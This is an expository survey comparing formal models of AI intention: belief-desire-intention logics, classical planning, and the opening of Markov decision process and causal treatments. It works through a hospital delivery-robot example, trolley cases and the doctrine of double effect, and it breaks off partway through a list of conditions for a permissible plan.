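# Formal models of AI intention compared: belief-desire-intention logics, classical planning, Markov decision processes and causal models

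## What is an intention, and what are the four ways of modelling one?

Formal models of intention are mathematical descriptions of an agent that can be used to work out what the agent intends. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built them since the 1980s. Some wanted robots and programs that stick to a plan, while others wanted to find out whether a system that someone else had built or trained caused a particular result on purpose.

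Formal models of intention fall into four traditions. In belief-desire-intention (BDI) models, an intention is a commitment. In classical planning, the nearest thing to an intention is a goal together with a plan for reaching it. Researchers using Markov decision processes (MDPs) look for intention as a pattern in the behaviour of an agent that maximises reward. In causal models, the intention lies in the agent's reason for choosing its action. The four approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same robot's intentions, partly because "intention" has more than one ordinary use.

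### Three senses of the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts with three uses of the word, which its author illustrates with the writing of the entry. The author intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, which is an intention for the future. The author is typing with the intention of producing an opening sentence, which is the purpose of something already under way. The author is also typing intentionally, rather than by accident. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened her own *Intention* (1957) with the same three headings. She thought it implausible that the word simply has three meanings, and most philosophers since have looked for what unites the three uses. In some cases, though, one use applies without another.

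A person can intend to review a book before opening it. The intention can't yet be the purpose of an action, because the person hasn't done anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson at first explained intention entirely through the reasons behind present actions, but later accepted that this left out such cases.

Anscombe's best-known example separates purpose from intentional action. A man pumping water into the supply of a house learns that the water is poisoned and carries on, saying that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. People who agree on all the facts of the case can still disagree about whether he poisons the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that he does, although he neither wants nor intends the deaths. Anscombe took intentional actions to be those to which a certain kind of "Why?" question applies, and held that the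 man's reply is not the right kind of answer, which suggests that he does not poison them intentionally.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) distinguished intending from acting intentionally with an example involving two video games. A player plays both at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the games are linked so that nobody can hit both, and the player knows this. Through skill the player hits the first target, and surely does so intentionally. If that required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the second. But it is irrational to intend two things one knows to be incompatible, and trying both games is not irrational. Bratman concluded that to do something intentionally one must intend something, though not necessarily that very thing. One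 can resist the argument by allowing exceptions to the demand for consistency. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's solution multiplies intention-like states.

Legal theory adds Jeremy Bentham's distinction between consequences that are "directly" intentional and those that are only "obliquely" so. Direct intent covers what the agent wants, as an end or as a means (something brought about because it helps achieve a further end). Oblique intent, which some authors call indirect intent, also includes side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain.

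In formal work, "intention" nearly always means either what an agent is committed to bringing about or the purpose with which it acts. BDI models represent commitment. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) models purpose, which it distinguishes from intentions for the future and from intentional action. An apparent conflict between the two kinds of model may therefore only reflect their different meanings of "intention".

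### What intentions do

An older view, which some philosophers still defend, reduces an intention to a desire plus a suitable belief. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, rejected this view and asked what role intentions for the future play in an agent's life. Intentions differ from desires in that a person can reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but would be mistaken to intend both.

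*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it is time to act. Deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Deciding in advance helps with both problems, provided that the intention then plays certain roles.

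His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has decided to take it, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions create such problems for means-end reasoning, the search for ways to achieve what one has already decided to do. A plan can start out with gaps, but the agent has to fill them in time for the plan to work.

An intention also rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman could take the afternoon limousine, but he already intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he drops the limousine before comparing it with anything. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting. He still compares these in the ordinary way, using his beliefs and desires, but his earlier intentions have left him fewer options to compare.

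None of this would help if he reopened the decision to fly every few minutes, so intentions must also resist reconsideration. But he has to think again if he comes to believe that he cannot do what he intends. The harder cases are those in which the plan is still feasible but looks a little worse than it did. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change his decision and the improvement would outweigh the effort of thinking it over. That is less likely if he has arranged the rest of the evening around the play.

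But he can't tell which case he is in without doing much of the thinking. Bratman answers that people rely on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves the person's desires well enough in the long run. So an agent can be right to act on an intention it would have dropped if it had stopped to reflect.

This last step is the most disputed part of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents the objection as a dilemma. If the benefits of a good habit count in favour of each act that follows from it, then deciding to do something becomes an extra reason to do it, which could be enough to justify carrying out a foolish decision. If they do not count, the agent has good reason to keep up a pattern of irrational acts. Bratman later argued that consistent and coherent plans are also part of governing oneself, which has value beyond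 its usefulness.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into an outline for an artificial agent whose plans serve largely to limit how much further reasoning it must do. For someone designing such an agent, it matters little whether philosophers could in principle reduce its intentions to beliefs and desires, because, as Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, intentions play a different role in the design. Cariani also stresses that deciding whether to reconsider must take less computation than deliberating, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. An agent with more computing power than its task requires gains little from resisting reconsideration, although it may still need to be predictable to others.

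### The four formalisms in brief

A BDI model keeps an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate components, so one can find out what the agent intends by looking at the intentions component. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three things called BDI: Bratman's philosophy, a family of logics with precise rules for what follows from an agent's attitudes, and a large body of software. Cohen and Levesque gave one of the earliest of these logics in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990).

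Classical planning starts from a known initial state, a set of actions with certain effects, and a goal. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. The model has no separate element for intention, so the reader has to infer it from the goal and the plan.

An MDP consists of states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. It usually also has a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and a good policy has a high expected sum of rewards. A policy can be just a long table that contains no goal or plan. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, therefore looks at how close a policy comes to making some outcome as likely as possible.

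The causal approach uses structural causal influence models. These are graphs of causes and effects, with equations relating the variables. Some variables represent the agent's decisions, and others represent its utilities, which measure how well things go for it. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have removed its reason to prefer the action it took. They check this definition against Ashton's list of requirements for algorithmic intent.

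### Building an agent and judging one

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends the BDI scheme for agents built around generative models. In such an agent, an intention might be a queue of calls to software tools. The designer can require a check, such as human approval, before a candidate goal becomes an intention, and can set how often the agent replans. For a designer, a model of intention is useful if agents built with it behave well, even if it doesn't match anyone's intuitions about what an intention really is.

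Someone judging an agent, by contrast, starts with a finished system and a record of what it did. Cano Córdoba has in mind cases like a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have no explicit goals to inspect, so an investigator can only infer their intentions, with varying confidence.

*Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts already infer a company's intent from its systematic policies, and proposes inferring an AI system's intent from its goal-directed behaviour in the same way. It treats the system's objective function, the quantity its developers set it to maximise, as even more direct evidence of purpose. That seems too strong for a trained system, because the objective records what the developers were aiming at, which may differ from what the system learned. As Cano Córdoba notes, training can stop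 early, or the agent may have learned in a slightly wrong model of the world. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) instead bases liability on whether somebody's deliberate decisions made this category of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the particular output.

The same formalism can serve both users, though they may need to apply it differently. A causal influence model, for example, can represent the world as the agent believes it to be or as it is. Ward and colleagues use the first kind of model to define an agent's intentions, but find the second more useful for inferring intentions from behaviour. They prove that the resulting definitions agree only under an assumption about how well the agent adapts to changes in its environment.

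### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Much of the case for commitment rests on the time and memory that deliberation takes. Computer scientists classify types of problem by how the time or memory needed to solve them in the worst case grows with the size of the input, *n*.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as *n*².
- NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that fast, even if finding one takes longer.
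- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains those that it can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

Strictly, the problems in these classes are yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a plan of at most ten steps?" Each class includes the ones before it. EXPTIME is known to be larger than P, but it is not known whether NP is larger than P. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A small instance of a hard problem can still be easy, and the one below takes a line of arithmetic.

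### The delivery example

A hospital robot has a parcel for a ward, and the ward's door is closed. The robot can open the door and go, go without opening it, or stay where it is. If it goes without opening the door, the door stops it. Whenever it passes through the doorway, it knocks over a bucket. Once through, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.9.

Delivery is worth 10 to the robot, the spill costs 1 and opening the door costs 0.5. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For opening the door and going, that is

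0.9 × 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 7.5.

| Choice | Door | Bucket | Chance of delivery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door and go | open | knocked over | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Go without opening | closed | upright | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | closed | upright | 0 | 0 |

So the robot opens the door and goes. Does it intend to deliver the parcel, an outcome it values but will fail to achieve one time in ten? Does it intend the door to be open, when an open door has no value to the robot in itself and opening it lowers the robot's payoff by 0.5? Does it intend to spill the bucket, when it would rather not but its choice makes the spill more likely than the delivery?

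## How do belief-desire-intention models represent commitment?

The formal study of BDI agents began with two logics from the early 1990s. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, with a condition on how long the goals last. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, which is closer to Bratman's view.

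Both logics describe attitudes with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world that fits the agent's information. In the delivery example, the door is closed in all of these worlds, so the robot believes that it is closed. The parcel reaches the ward in some of them but not in others, so the robot believes neither that the delivery will succeed nor that it will fail. An accessibility relation links the agent's situation to the worlds that matter for a given attitude. Both logics have one relation for belief and another for goals, and Rao and Georgeff's logic has a third for intention.

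### Intention as a persistent goal

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single line of events. The agent chooses some of the worlds it believes possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all of the chosen ones. This rules out goals that the agent thinks it can't achieve. It also has the odd result that everything the agent believes is a goal, so a robot that believes the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, describe these goals as desires that the agent has already filtered through its beliefs. They give a slightly simplified definition of intention, in three steps:

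1. The agent has an achievement goal that *p* if it has the goal that *p* will eventually be true and believes that *p* is false now.
2. The agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it will also keep this achievement goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.
3. The agent intends *p* if it has a persistent goal that *p* and believes that at some point it will do something that brings *p* about.

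Commitment comes in at the second step. An ordinary wish can lapse because the agent gets distracted, but a persistent goal can't.

Cohen and Levesque's own third step is more demanding, and it can handle a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A nephew sets out by car to murder his uncle. His nerves make him drive badly, and on the way he hits and kills a man on foot, not knowing that this man is his uncle. He has caused the death he was committed to causing, but surely not in the way he intended. In the full definition, as restated in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), the agent is committed to bringing about *p* right after coming to believe that some action of its own is about to do so. The crash does not meet this definition because the man did not believe beforehand that he was about to kill his uncle.

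The original definition also lets an agent drop a persistent goal for some further reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who has forgotten the key to the dormitory and plans to climb the wall. Another student then comes home and opens the door, so climbing the wall is now pointless, although the first student has not done it and still could.

The delivery robot fails the third step. In some of its belief worlds the parcel doesn't arrive, so the robot doesn't believe that its actions will result in delivery. Strictly, it does not intend to deliver the parcel. Because the logic has no probabilities, a designer who wants the robot to have this intention must leave the unlikely failures out of its belief worlds.

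### Singh's objections

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh published three objections to the theory. Creel (2005), an earlier thesis also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, quotes and discusses them.

One objection is to a theorem about when goals come true. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, and that an agent can drop a persistent goal only when it believes that the goal has come true or never will. It follows that if the agent never comes to believe that the goal is impossible, and is never wrong in believing that it has come true, the goal will come true. Singh gave the example of having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. As long as Singh never gives up hope and never wrongly believes that Kohl is there, the theorem implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them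 tries to make it happen.

Singh also pointed out that an agent can't intend to repeat what it has just done, because an achievement goal has to be something the agent believes is false. In Creel's example, a farmer who has just grown alfalfa could not intend to grow alfalfa next season.

The remaining objection involves a cafeteria worker with orders for one coffee and one tea, who picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. Under the theory, an agent fulfils an intention to carry out a sequence of actions only if it believes at the start that it is about to carry out the whole sequence. The worker has no such belief about either drink, and so fulfils neither intention, even if both drinks are served correctly.

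Creel and colleagues accept all three objections and revise the theory. They make an expected result part of every intention to act, so a lumberjack can intend each chop because each makes a deeper cut. For the cafeteria example, they distinguish a weak intention, a commitment without a settled plan, from a strong intention, which adds the belief that a particular action is about to succeed. The worker weakly intends to serve both drinks and forms a strong intention after choosing one. To answer the objection about Kohl and the mountain, they assume that agents do not procrastinate forever. An agent will eventually form a strong intention to achieve its goal unless it comes to think the goal impossible.

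The first two repairs seem reasonable, although Chisholm's nephew now fulfils his weak intention by accident. The third assumes the missing link between commitment and action instead of explaining it. It also fits the delivery robot poorly, because a robot that is never certain of success never has a strong intention to deliver, even though it delivers the parcel nine times out of ten.

In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh also calls for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of limited agents, and finds Cohen and Levesque's definition unsatisfactory. Their definition leaves out much of what mattered to Bratman, since its conditions for persistence don't include the effort of reconsidering or the value of the goal.

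### Worlds with choices in them

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each world has a single past and a branching future. The branches within a world represent the actions open to the agent, and different worlds represent what the agent doesn't know. Something is "optional" if it is true on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it is true on all of them. Before the robot sets out, it is optional that the door will be open, because the robot can open it or leave it alone.

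Each belief world must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same tree with some branches possibly cut off. Each goal world must have a corresponding intention world, which may have even fewer branches. (The logic uses goals in place of desires because an agent's goals, unlike its desires, must be consistent with each other.) The cuts represent the agent's choices as it selects the futures it wants from those it believes are open, and then the ones it will try to bring about from those it wants.

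Several rules follow from this structure or supplement it. An agent can intend to reach a result only if reaching it is one of its goals and it believes this is one of its options. If the agent intends to do a basic action now, it attempts the action, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. The agent eventually gives up every intention, whether or not it has succeeded.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) shows how to build such a model from a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events with their probabilities and payoffs. Each possible outcome of the chance events becomes a separate world. The delivery example has one world with probability 0.9, in which going through the doorway leads to a delivery, and another with probability 0.1, in which it doesn't. Both worlds contain the same three branches: opening the door and going, going without opening it, and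 staying. The first branch has a payoff of 8.5 in the world where delivery succeeds and −1.5 in the other, which gives the same expected value of 7.5 as before. The other branches have a payoff of 0, so each intention world keeps only the first branch.

The robot intends whatever is true in both intention worlds, so it intends to open the door and go. It also intends to knock over the bucket, which happens in both worlds, but not to deliver the parcel, which happens in only one. Most people would say instead that the robot intends to deliver the parcel and doesn't intend to knock over the bucket.

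Rao and Georgeff's earlier paper allows the robot to intend the delivery even though it can't guarantee success. The paper represents an action's success and failure as different branches of the same world, so the robot can cut off the failure branch too. Whether the robot intends to deliver the parcel therefore depends on how the modeller represents chance.

### What happens when the ward cancels

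These rules relate an agent's attitudes at one moment. To describe how intentions last, Rao and Georgeff add one of three further axioms. The axiom of blind commitment is

INTEND(inevitably, eventually *p*) → inevitably [INTEND(inevitably, eventually *p*) until BEL(*p*)].

In words, an agent that intends *p* to come about on every branch will keep this intention until it believes *p*. Under the other two axioms, a single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that *p* is an option, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when *p* is no longer one of its goals.

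Suppose the ward cancels the delivery when the robot is halfway there. The robot hasn't delivered the parcel but still could. In a second version, the ward also locks its door permanently, so the robot can no longer deliver it.

| Commitment | Ward cancels, delivery still possible | Ward cancels and bolts the door |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | carries on | carries on |
| Single-minded | carries on | stops |
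| Open-minded | stops | stops |

After the cancellation, the delivery is still possible but no longer worth making, so only the open-minded robot drops it. The single-minded robot must even keep the delivery as a goal, because in this logic an agent can intend only what is among its goals. This fits Rao and Georgeff's later description, in which single-minded agents let new beliefs end their commitments, but only open-minded agents also let new desires end them. Blindly committed agents refuse any change to their beliefs or desires that conflicts with their intentions.

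The blind robot at the bolted door must give up its intention some day, and it can do so only when it believes that it has delivered the parcel. It will therefore inevitably come to believe this. Rao and Georgeff prove this as a theorem and add that an agent whose beliefs are always true will actually succeed. The result is much like the one Singh attacked, and they acknowledge that it is weak because the proof works whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove a more useful version for single-minded agents that do only what they intend and keep their beliefs about the outcome while acting.

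Cohen and Levesque's basic persistent goal corresponds to single-minded commitment, and the version with an additional reason for stopping corresponds to open-minded commitment. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. That seems a sensible design for a hospital, where the robot would turn back when the ward cancelled but would not keep reconsidering its route. The axioms only describe when an agent may give up an intention, and don't address Bratman's harder question of when it should reconsider one.

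Branching time helps with another puzzle about commitment, posed by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. A rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell from mortal danger. Confident of success, he concludes that she will be safe and drops the intention as unnecessary. If the future is a single line, blocking this reasoning takes some care. Meyer and colleagues explain that in a branching future, the rescuer believes only that she is safe on at least one branch. She may not be safe on others, so he has no reason to drop the intention.

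### Must the robot intend the spill?

An agent that intends one thing and believes it will cause another should not automatically intend the second. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. Logicians call this the side-effect problem, and it is hard to avoid in models that treat an agent as intending whatever is true in every possible world it chooses. If the patient chooses only among worlds she believes possible, and the filling hurts in all of those worlds where she has it, then every world she chooses with a filling also includes the pain, so the model counts the pain as intended.

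Cohen and Levesque use persistence to avoid the conclusion that the robot intends the spill. The robot may believe now that delivering the parcel means knocking over the bucket, and later learn that it can steer round the bucket. It would then drop the spill as a goal without believing either that the spill had happened or that it never would. So the spill was not a persistent goal, and the robot did not intend it.

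Rao and Georgeff object that the problem returns if the robot never changes its mind about the bucket. Creel, however, lists even such permanent beliefs among those that do not turn a side effect into a persistent goal.

The delivery example suggests that both have a point. If the robot discovers halfway that the parcel has fallen to pieces, it goes home and no longer has the spill as a goal, although the bucket is still standing and could still fall. The spill therefore wasn't a persistent goal, and this one case shows that there is no general rule. If the trip goes to plan, however, the robot has the spill as a goal until it sees the bucket fall, and believes all along that its own action will knock the bucket over. That satisfies all three steps of the simplified definition. So whether the robot intends the spill when it sets out depends on what happens later, and on an ordinary successful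 trip it does intend it. Creel and colleagues, whose revised theory inherits this treatment of side effects, admit that it works "for the wrong reasons".

Rao and Georgeff solve the problem by allowing intention worlds that correspond to none of the agent's belief worlds. The robot can have an intention world in which the parcel arrives and the bucket stays upright. It doesn't believe this world is possible, but because the bucket stays upright in one of its intention worlds, it does not intend the spill. It can still take account of the spill by asking for a mop, much as the patient can bring a painkiller. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) also treats the problem in linear-time logic, so solving it doesn't require branching time.

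Rao and Georgeff's logic allows the robot with the bucket not to intend the spill, but doesn't guarantee this. If a modeller leaves out the extra world, as the decision-tree construction does, the robot intends the spill. The solution also covers only consequences that the agent believes will follow. An agent still intends every logical truth and everything that follows logically from its other intentions, which Rao and Georgeff acknowledge as a version of the problem of logical omniscience. By 1995 they had a family of BDI logics, with different links between belief, desire and intention, and saw no need for a single correct one.

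### Intentions as a database

In 2009 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a more modest theory, in which an agent's beliefs and intentions form a database that its planner uses. The planner works out what to do and adds the results to the database, which must stay consistent. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham formalized the idea in 2010.

An intention in this theory is an action with a time attached. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 23*, defines a partial plan as a finite set of such pairs. The delivery robot's plan could be

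{(open the door, 1), (go through, 2)}.

An open door is a precondition for going through the doorway. The robot believes that the door will be open at time 2, but only because it assumes that it will carry out its first intention. The theory therefore separates beliefs that depend on the agent's plans from those that don't.

This separation matters when something changes. New information takes priority over existing plans, so if the robot learns that the door has jammed and it can no longer carry out both intentions, it has to give up at least one. But adopting a new intention doesn't change beliefs that don't depend on the agent's plans. If the robot believes the door is jammed, intending to go through it doesn't change that belief. In 2020 Marc van Zee and colleagues gave the theory a branching-time logic, in which an agent remains committed to its intended actions as long as it could still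 perform them all with their preconditions satisfied.

On this view, the ward's cancellation does not by itself remove anything from the database, because the robot can still open the door and go through. The planner has to delete the entries. The robot believes that the bucket will fall if the plan goes ahead, but it doesn't intend the spill, because the spill is not an action in the plan. This solves the side-effect problem simply. However, the delivery isn't an action in the plan either, so the robot doesn't intend that. Even if the robot added "put the parcel down" at time 3, nothing would mark that step as the purpose of the other two. Pacuit mentions richer plans, with conditions, subplans and goals.

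### Inside a BDI program

Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic control example illustrates Bratman's problem of limited time. The wind can change while a program is still calculating the best landing sequence, or while aircraft are following it. Their system therefore stores its chosen course of action as its intention and reconsiders it only after potentially significant changes. This works only if the system can recognise such changes immediately, which is a strong assumption in a busy environment.

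Most BDI programs do not work out their plans from scratch. A programmer writes a plan library in advance, in which each plan has an event that triggers it, a context in which it applies, and a list of steps. The robot's library might include this one:

```
trigger:  request to take a parcel to a ward
context:  the robot has the parcel; the ward's door is closed
steps:    get the door open; go through; put the parcel down
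```

An interpreter, the part of the program that runs the plans, then repeats a loop along these lines:

1. Read messages and sensors, update the beliefs, and note any new events.
2. Take an event and find the plans that it triggers.
3. Discard the plans whose context is false according to the current beliefs.
4. Choose one of those left and add it to the intentions.
5. Carry out the next step of one intention. If the step is a goal, such as getting the door open, treat it as a new event.
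6. Remove intentions that are complete or can't continue.

Because a step in a plan can itself be a goal, the robot can set off before deciding whether to push the door or call a porter. Bratman described agents filling in their plans gradually in this way, and Meyer and colleagues note that Cohen and Levesque's logic does not model it. Some systems also call a planner when no plan in the library fits.

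When the ward cancels the delivery, the robot's program receives the message as an event. If the programmer has written a plan that responds by deleting the delivery, the robot stops. Otherwise it carries on, as a single-minded robot would. In AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, the failure of one plan can also remove the whole intention, whereas a single-minded agent would look for another way to achieve its goal. A program's commitment strategy therefore depends on its interpreter and its plans, and may not match any of the three axioms.

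The approach has had practical uses. The Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program, began with fault detection on the Space Shuttle, according to Creel, and in 1995 Rao and Georgeff reported that an air-traffic system called OASIS was on trial at Sydney airport. But they also wrote that theory and software had developed with little or no connection, and that many system builders saw little use for logics that computers couldn't handle efficiently. They tried to close the gap by giving up some of the logic's expressive power. In a 2017 review, Andreas Herzig and colleagues still found that the two lines of work had developed separately, without much benefit to either.

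Meyer and colleagues cite an almost perfect match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and an agent programming language called GOAL. The main exception is that GOAL can't express the persistence of intentions, the part of the logic that represents commitment. A logic called KARO, which they also describe, comes closer to software by treating "commit" and "uncommit" as actions that change the agent's agenda. An agent can't uncommit from an action while it still intends any of its results. Once the ward's cancellation removes the robot's desire to deliver, the robot can take the trip off its agenda. A programmer can implement this agenda change more easily than a condition on an infinite future.

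### Systems that learn

If a robot stores a list of intentions, its designer can apply Rao and Georgeff's logic by taking the intention worlds to be those in which the robot carries out the list. A neural network that learned to deliver parcels by trial and error may have no such list. Creel notes that possible worlds lack any "architectural grounding", meaning that the theory doesn't connect them to parts of a working system. This is a serious problem for a learned system because the logic doesn't define intention in terms of anything else. Two observers could agree about everything the network does, and about its beliefs and goals, and still attribute different intentions to it.

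The axioms narrow the choice a little. An agent that intends to go through the doorway now will at least try, so a robot that stays where it is had no such intention. But the logic also allows agents to do things they don't intend, so seeing the robot go through the doorway doesn't establish that it intended to, let alone that it intended to deliver the parcel.

Cohen and Levesque's definition looks more promising because an observer could test whether a goal persists, for instance by putting obstacles or distractions in the robot's way. But to set up the test, the observer would have to know what the robot believes and which worlds it has chosen. Both are primitives of the logic, and they are just as hard to find in a trained network.

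Creel answers that the theory is a specification for designing artificial agents, not a description of anyone's mind. That is a good reply for designers, because "turn back if the ward cancels" is a useful requirement for a robot of any construction, and they can test whether the robot meets it. It doesn't help an investigator with a finished system, who would need another way to find out what the network believes and wants. The axioms could then rule out some accounts of its intentions as incoherent, but the investigator would already have done the hardest part.

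## How does classical planning separate ends, means and side effects?

A classical planner can't run until someone writes down its goal. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) points out that this explicit goal makes the planner's intention trivial to find. An investigator then only has to sort the plan's other effects into means and side effects.

They also argue that a list of utilities could not replace the goal. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. In their other example, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and each hits a dog to avoid hitting a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs. That example is less convincing, since a liking for killing dogs would normally show up in the utilities.

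### The delivery as a planning task

Classical planning began in the 1960s with the problem of making a wheeled robot act on its own. STRIPS (1971), an early planner, computed how the robot Shakey could move around, push objects and unblock doors. Classical planning assumes that the initial state is known and that the effects of each action are certain. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) lists further assumptions: there are finitely many possible states, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and a plan either achieves the goal or doesn't.

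A planning task consists of a set of variables, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact is a variable with a particular value, such as "door = open". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the agent performs it and the goal holds at the end.

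The delivery example needs four variables, for the door, the robot's position, the bucket and the parcel. Classical planning has to treat success as certain instead of giving it a 0.9 chance.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | door = closed | door := open |
| Go through | door = open, robot = corridor | robot := ward, bucket := knocked over |
| Put the parcel down | robot = ward, parcel = on robot | parcel := delivered |

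At the start, the door is closed, the robot is in the corridor, the bucket is upright and the parcel is on the robot. The goal is the single fact "parcel = delivered". The planner returns the three actions in the order the table lists them.

If the goal is to make a delivery, the delivery is the end and the plan is the means. If the plan also leaves a door open and causes a spill, this doesn't yet distinguish those two effects, since the goal mentions neither.

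### Deleting an effect

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, tell them apart with a counterfactual test:

1. Pick a fact and find the actions in the plan that have it as an effect.
2. Delete that effect from one or more of these actions, and leave their other effects alone.
3. Run the plan again from the initial state, skipping any action whose preconditions no longer hold.
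4. If some choice of deletions makes part of the goal fail, the fact is a means to that part of the goal.

Impossible actions must be skipped because, under the usual rules, a single one invalidates the whole plan and leaves no final state to examine.

If opening the door no longer made the door open, the robot couldn't go through the doorway and would skip that step. It would still be in the corridor, so it couldn't put the parcel down in the ward, and the goal would fail. The open door is therefore a means. If going through the doorway no longer knocked over the bucket, the robot would still reach the ward and deliver the parcel, so the spill is a side effect.

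Most people would give these answers, which were hard to derive in the BDI logics. The delivery counts, slightly oddly, as a means to itself, because deleting it also makes the goal fail.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had earlier sketched a test that takes less computation, in which an effect is a means to a later one if it is a precondition of some earlier action in the plan. This also gives the right answers for the door and the bucket. But suppose the robot must also send a report, which it could do from anywhere, and sends it after the delivery. The test then counts the open door as a means to sending the report, just because the robot went through the doorway first. Lindner and colleagues object that the test ignores how different actions can serve different parts of a goal, and that it misses causes made up of several actions together.

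### Lights, candles and switches

The second step includes the words "one or more" because several actions in a plan can produce the same effect. In one example from Lindner and colleagues, the goal is for an object to be visible, and the plan both switches on an electric light and lights a candle, each of which illuminates the room. If the test deleted only one occurrence of "room illuminated", the object would still be visible, and the illumination would not count as a means. If the test deletes both, the object is no longer visible, so the illumination correctly counts as a means.

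Always deleting every occurrence of an action would fail in a different case. Suppose that pressing a switch toggles a lamp, and the plan presses it twice. Deleting both presses leaves the lamp's final state unchanged, but deleting only one reverses it. The test therefore has to consider every subset of the occurrences.

Under this rule, actions can count as means even when they seem to serve no end. If the lamp is off at the start and the goal is for it to be off at the end, pressing the switch twice achieves nothing. Yet each press counts as a means, because without it the other press would leave the lamp on.

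### Two trolley cases

A runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can push a big man off a footbridge, and his body will stop the tram. Many people think pulling the lever is permissible but pushing the man is not, although both actions save five people and kill one.

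Lindner and colleagues model the tram as an exogenous action, an event that happens at set times whatever the agent does. The goal in both cases is for the five to be alive. When the bystander pulls the lever, the five survive because the tram has left their track. They would survive even if the tram didn't kill the man, so his death is a side effect. Pushing the big man changes his state from "on bridge" to "dead on track". Without that effect, he would still be on the bridge and the tram would kill the five, so his death is a means.

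The result for the footbridge depends on treating "dead on track" as a single fact. A modeller could just as well use two variables, one for where the man is and one for whether he is alive. Deleting only his death would then leave him alive on the track, where he would still stop the tram, so his death would count as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, nobody has found a clear solution. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further the agent's own purpose, even if the harm itself is of no use. A planner could follow Quinn by also checking whether the man's position is a means, which it is in both models.

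A second weakness of the definition is that it allows deletions only from the agent's own actions. In the lever case, the tram causes the death, so there is nothing to delete. The answer happens to be right, but a harm that comes about only through an exogenous action can never count as a means, however useful the harm is.

### Double effect, and the work of checking it

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. To apply it to plans, Lindner and colleagues give every action and fact a number for its moral value. A plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

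- None of its actions is bad in itself.
- At least one fact in the goal is good.
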